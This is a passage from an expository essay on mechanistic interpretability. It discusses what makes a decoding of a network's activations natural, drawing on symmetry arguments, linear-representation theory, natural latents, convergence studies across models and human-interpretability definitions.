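where the semicolon separates the rows. For three adults and one child, the original network computes 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and the new one computes 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7. They agree for every other group as well, so nothing in the network's behaviour makes "adults" more basic than "people".

The change doesn't affect which properties a linear probe can read. If the weights w read a property from h, the weights wR⁻¹ read it from Rh. But the change does alter distances and angles, unless R is a rotation or a reflection. Under a standard based on single numbers or on even spacing, a property could therefore count as natural in one network but not in another that behaves identically.

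A non-linear function between the two layers removes most of this freedom. ReLU, a common choice, replaces every negative number with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by a quarter turn, we get (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the later weights can no longer undo the rotation. They can still undo a reordering of the neurons, or a rescaling of each neuron by a positive number. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that the neurons in each feedforward network (MLP) of a transformer can be reordered independently of the other MLPs.

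ReLU thus makes the neurons special axes, but the residual stream has no such axes. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes how to rotate the whole stream without changing what a transformer computes. In every layer, each matrix that writes to the stream must apply the same rotation, and each matrix that reads from the stream must undo it. This works with RMSNorm, which divides an activation by a measure of its size, because a rotation doesn't change that size.

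So there is a principled reason to treat individual neurons in an MLP as candidates for interpretation, but not individual coordinates of the residual stream. The neurons may still be hard to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Favoured axes can also impose a pattern of their own. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, with two versions of the function tanh. The usual version applies tanh to each number separately. The other applies it to the length of the whole activation and leaves the direction alone:

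new activation = tanh(length) × direction.

The tanh function is usually applied to each coordinate of a vector, but it can instead be applied to the vector's length, leaving the direction unchanged. Both versions turn (1, 0) into (0.76, 0). But the usual version turns (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76), while the other turns it into (0.63, 0.63), so only the usual version treats the axes differently from other directions. The representations tended to form separate clusters with the usual version but remained continuous with the other. Bird obtained similar results with functions related to ReLU, and suggests that some of the discrete features researchers find are side effects of design choices.

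These were small networks, and the same effect may be weaker in a large language model. But a decoding can be natural for a network's architecture without matching any real division in the subject matter. This matters if we want to conclude that the world itself comes in those clusters, but not if we only want to describe how the network works.

### Why training might favour directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that the training task helps to make a network represent gender or language along a direction. The network's architecture alone doesn't explain why it would.

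A language model converts a text x into a list of numbers f(x), and has another list g(y) for each token y that could come next. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). For two possible tokens, this gives

ln [P(king) / P(queen)] = f(x) · [g(king) − g(queen)].

Suppose that whenever a text leaves gender open, a male word is four times as likely as a female one, for royalty and commoners alike. A well-trained model then satisfies

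f(x) · [g(king) − g(queen)] = f(x) · [g(man) − g(woman)] = ln 4

for all such texts. The two differences must therefore match, apart from any part at right angles to every one of these f(x). So the model has a direction for gender, although its training never mentioned directions.

This depends on a strong assumption about the odds. Jiang and colleagues have a second argument, for texts that make clear which of the two words is right. Here the probability of the wrong word should be close to zero, so training keeps pushing the two words' lists further apart. They prove that, in a simplified task where the texts' lists stay fixed, gradient descent (the usual training method) gradually turns all the differences for one concept towards the same direction. Linear representations also emerged in their simulations, and tests on LLaMA-2 confirmed some of the theory's predictions.

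The equation gives some protection against gruesome concepts. Call a word "crossed" if it is male and royal or female and common, so that "king" and "woman" are crossed but "queen" and "man" are not. The log odds of a crossed word are ln 4 among royal words and −ln 4 among common words. The differences g(king) − g(queen) and g(woman) − g(man) therefore point in opposite directions, and no single direction can encode "crossed" as it encodes gender. Jiang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their equation. If male and female words were equally likely, both log odds would be zero and the equation would not favour either concept. An imbalance in the text therefore breaks Goodman's symmetry here, not anything about the words "male" and "crossed".

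The theory's assumptions limit how far we can rely on it. All its concepts are binary, each token determines the value of every concept, and its main results assume that every combination of values appears in training. It also describes only the last step of a language model, which combines f(x) with g(y), whereas most probes read earlier layers. In those layers, as Marks found with XORs, a linear probe can sometimes read a gruesome property too. The theory gives researchers a reason to try linear decoders first, but it doesn't show that a linear decoding must be right or that a non-linear one must be wrong.

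The training task also doesn't determine the angles between directions. We can replace every g(y) with R g(y) and adjust every f(x) to compensate without changing any of the probabilities. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent nevertheless tends to make the directions for independent concepts nearly perpendicular. If so, the ordinary geometry of activations depends partly on how training proceeds, and we can't infer it from the probabilities the finished network produces.

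### Concepts that different learners share

We could judge how natural a decoding is by checking whether other networks arrive at it too. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the idea that very different learners, including people, tend to form the same high-level concepts because they live in the same world. Green would then be more natural than grue because most learners would come to use it.

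*Natural Latents* (2025) gives part of this idea a mathematical form. Take two parts of the world that someone can observe. A hidden variable is natural, in this sense, if it meets two conditions:

- Once we know the variable, one part tells us nothing more about the other.
- We could work out the variable from either part alone.

For example, suppose a bag contains either only green marbles or only red ones, and we draw two handfuls. The colour of the marbles meets both conditions. The property "green if the first marble is unscratched, and red otherwise" fails because we can't work it out from the second handful, which doesn't reveal whether the first marble is scratched. We can therefore rule the property out without having to judge whether it is artificial.

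The paper shows that, when two agents describe the same world with different hidden variables, these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent can translate such a variable into the other's. This guarantees only that a translation exists, so the agents still have to find out which words refer to which variables. The conditions also don't exclude every grue-like predicate. If we draw both handfuls before Goodman's date t, a bag of grue marbles is a bag of green marbles, and the two conditions can't distinguish them.

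The paper argues that real networks should often learn such variables, because a system with limited capacity has to summarise its input, and a system that can't rely on any single input has to track information that many inputs share. This is plausible, but it doesn't prove that trained networks learn them.

### Do networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network processes images and another processes text. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis.

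To test this, researchers can take 1,024 pictures with captions and give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture, they find the ten other pictures with the nearest activations and the ten captions with activations nearest to its own caption's, then count how many of those captions belong to those pictures. If the two models had nothing in common, the average overlap would be 10/1,023, or about 1%.

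This comparison doesn't require anyone to interpret an activation or label a property in advance. It can also distinguish between two vocabularies. "Cat" is closer to "dog" than to "dogs" in a network that stores species and grammatical number, but closer to "dogs" in one that stores species and the mixed property. If most networks had the first pattern, we would have evidence for grammatical number without first deciding that it was natural.

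Much depends on how researchers measure similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that many popular measures rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. Longer activation vectors score as more similar by chance. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions, repeating the whole search over layers, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

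Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA, a popular measure, compares the pattern of similarities among all the items. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances or the overall geometry.

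*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the correction but disputes part of the conclusion. Unlike CKA, the neighbour measure looks only at nearby items and ignores exact distances, so the paper introduces a measure that also ignores exact distances but covers the whole set of items. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counts how many links the two models share. On the same collection of 204 pairs, this measure also rose with the models' size, and its correlation with the neighbour measure was 0.968.

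They then required the models to agree on distances as well:

| Effect of a mismatch in distance | Score kept, nearest neighbours | Score kept, links across the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 100% | 100% |
| A 10% mismatch loses about 9% of the credit | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| A 10% mismatch loses about 61% of the credit | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| A 1% mismatch loses about 63% of the credit | 5.8% | 5.5% |

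Scores had to fall as the requirement became stricter, so the fall proves little. The scores also rose less with model size, which is more informative. Larger models seem to be more alike in which items they group together, but it is much less clear that they are more alike in how far apart they place them. A standard based on convergence could therefore support a claim that two things are neighbours, but would give at best weak support to a claim about exact spacing, such as the logarithmic scale for numbers.

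*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence of convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what networks are converging towards. They might be converging towards the structure of the world, or towards the structure of the pictures and texts that people put online.

Networks can also share neighbours while using different axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers with the same design but different random starting weights compute the same function, up to a rotation of the residual stream. The architecture allows such rotations. According to the paper, some directions stay the same if the models share their input and output weights, but all of them can rotate if they don't. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) suggests that an easy way to make networks use the same axes is to give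 them the same early layers and freeze these during training. So two networks may use the same axis because they share some weights, rather than because each learned it independently.

### High similarity with different insides

A high similarity score doesn't show that two networks work in the same way. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) compared recordings from mouse brains with each other and examined several artificial networks. They found that a small, unrepresentative group of neurons could produce nearly the same similarity scores as the whole population. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and altered the training to change how the work was divided among the neurons, but the similarity measures didn't detect the change.

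*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example, with two networks that behave identically. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every pixel it can receive. The researchers could also see how the network built up the picture by drawing one for each hidden neuron, with every pixel coloured according to how active the neuron was there.

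One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which website visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation, then trained another network in the usual way to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but the hidden neurons looked completely different.

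They call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. "Fractured" means the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, as if it had one way of adding numbers for physics and another for calculus. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the colour of someone's hair also changes the leaves behind them. The bred network came closer to the ideal of one mechanism for each concept, with little interference between them. Changing its weights one at a time also varied the picture in more meaningful ways.

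This shows that networks can behave identically and still have different internal variables. It is weaker evidence against convergence in language models, because training a network to draw one fixed picture does little to favour general concepts, while training it to predict billions of different sentences might. Kumar and colleagues only hypothesize that the result extends to large models, and they don't claim that the usual training method always produces it.

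The example also raises a problem for the convergence standard. If gradient descent usually produces fractured representations, many networks could be fractured in similar ways. Those representations would then count as natural, and the bred network's tidier one would be the exception. Clusters that come from a popular activation function would count as natural too. To rule out such shared artefacts, we would have to compare networks that differ in design, data and training method, but most comparisons so far involve transformers trained by gradient descent.

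### What people can reason with

On one view, a decoding is natural if it expresses what the network does in terms that a person can follow, because people have to be able to think with an interpretation to use it to predict or correct a network. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *Position* using symmetries, which are changes that leave something important the same.

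The first symmetry concerns prediction. Let M be the model, T a translation from its variables into a person's terms, and H the person's own way of predicting the answer. The model is interpretable in this respect only if, for every input x,

T(M(x)) = H(T(x)).

We get the same answer whether we run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and let a person predict the output. In the paper's example, the model receives two numbers and outputs a third. The translation reads the inputs as answers to "is it a one?" and "is it red?", and the output as the answer to "is it even?". For the input (0, 0), the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". A person told that the object is not a one and not red also answers "even".

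The other three symmetries deal with problems that remain:

- The model should keep only the information that matters to its answer. Otherwise nobody could check all the inputs, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions.
- The translation should preserve concepts. We may translate "black" as "noir", because the two words apply to the same things, but not as "un".
- The model should have a structure that the person can reason about. A student who can only think in straight-line relationships won't follow a model that uses squares, although a researcher might.

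Some critics say interpretability can't have a universal definition because it depends on the person and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply that the form of their definition is universal, and that the person is one of its terms. This seems right, but the definition takes the translation and the person's ways of reasoning as given, and a researcher examining a trained network's internals has neither.

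If we could choose the translation freely, Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted alignment maps would apply again. Requiring the translation to preserve concepts rules out many perverse choices, but not all of them, because a person who grew up with "grue" would have different concepts to preserve and would find different models interpretable.

The definition is also strict. Barbiero and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders fail the last symmetry if the mapping from their concepts to the task is arbitrary, and ordinary language models would probably fail as well. This strictness is reasonable for someone designing a medical model that doctors must be able to follow. But for someone trying to understand an existing network, no decoding would count as natural, including the correct one.

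A network may use variables that match no human concept. Suppose part of a network repeats a step several times and keeps count. The count matters to the computation but doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output. A researcher who looks at the texts that make it large or small might see no pattern and dismiss it as noise. To understand the count, the researcher would need to examine its role in the rest of the computation.

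A network may have abilities that don't correspond to any variable inside it. A chess program that always moves its knights legally doesn't need to contain a component that represents the rule for knights. Many small mechanisms could together produce legal moves, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. If we insisted on finding a human concept in the activations, we could end up with a decoder that supplies the rule instead of reading it from the network.

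It is also hard to say what counts as one concept. "Dog" covers many breeds, and a network might store the breeds, the general category or some combination. People can also learn new concepts. Few people would think of adding two numbers by rotating points around circles, but people can follow the explanation once someone has worked it out. If "can reason with" includes concepts that people could learn, the standard excludes much less, and nobody knows in advance how much it excludes.

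Even without knowing the right interpretation, researchers can at least test a proposed description by giving it to people and asking them to predict the network's output on new inputs. Success would show that the description is useful to those people on those inputs. It wouldn't show that the network uses the same concepts, because a person who knows the subject can often predict a correct answer without knowing how the network reached it.
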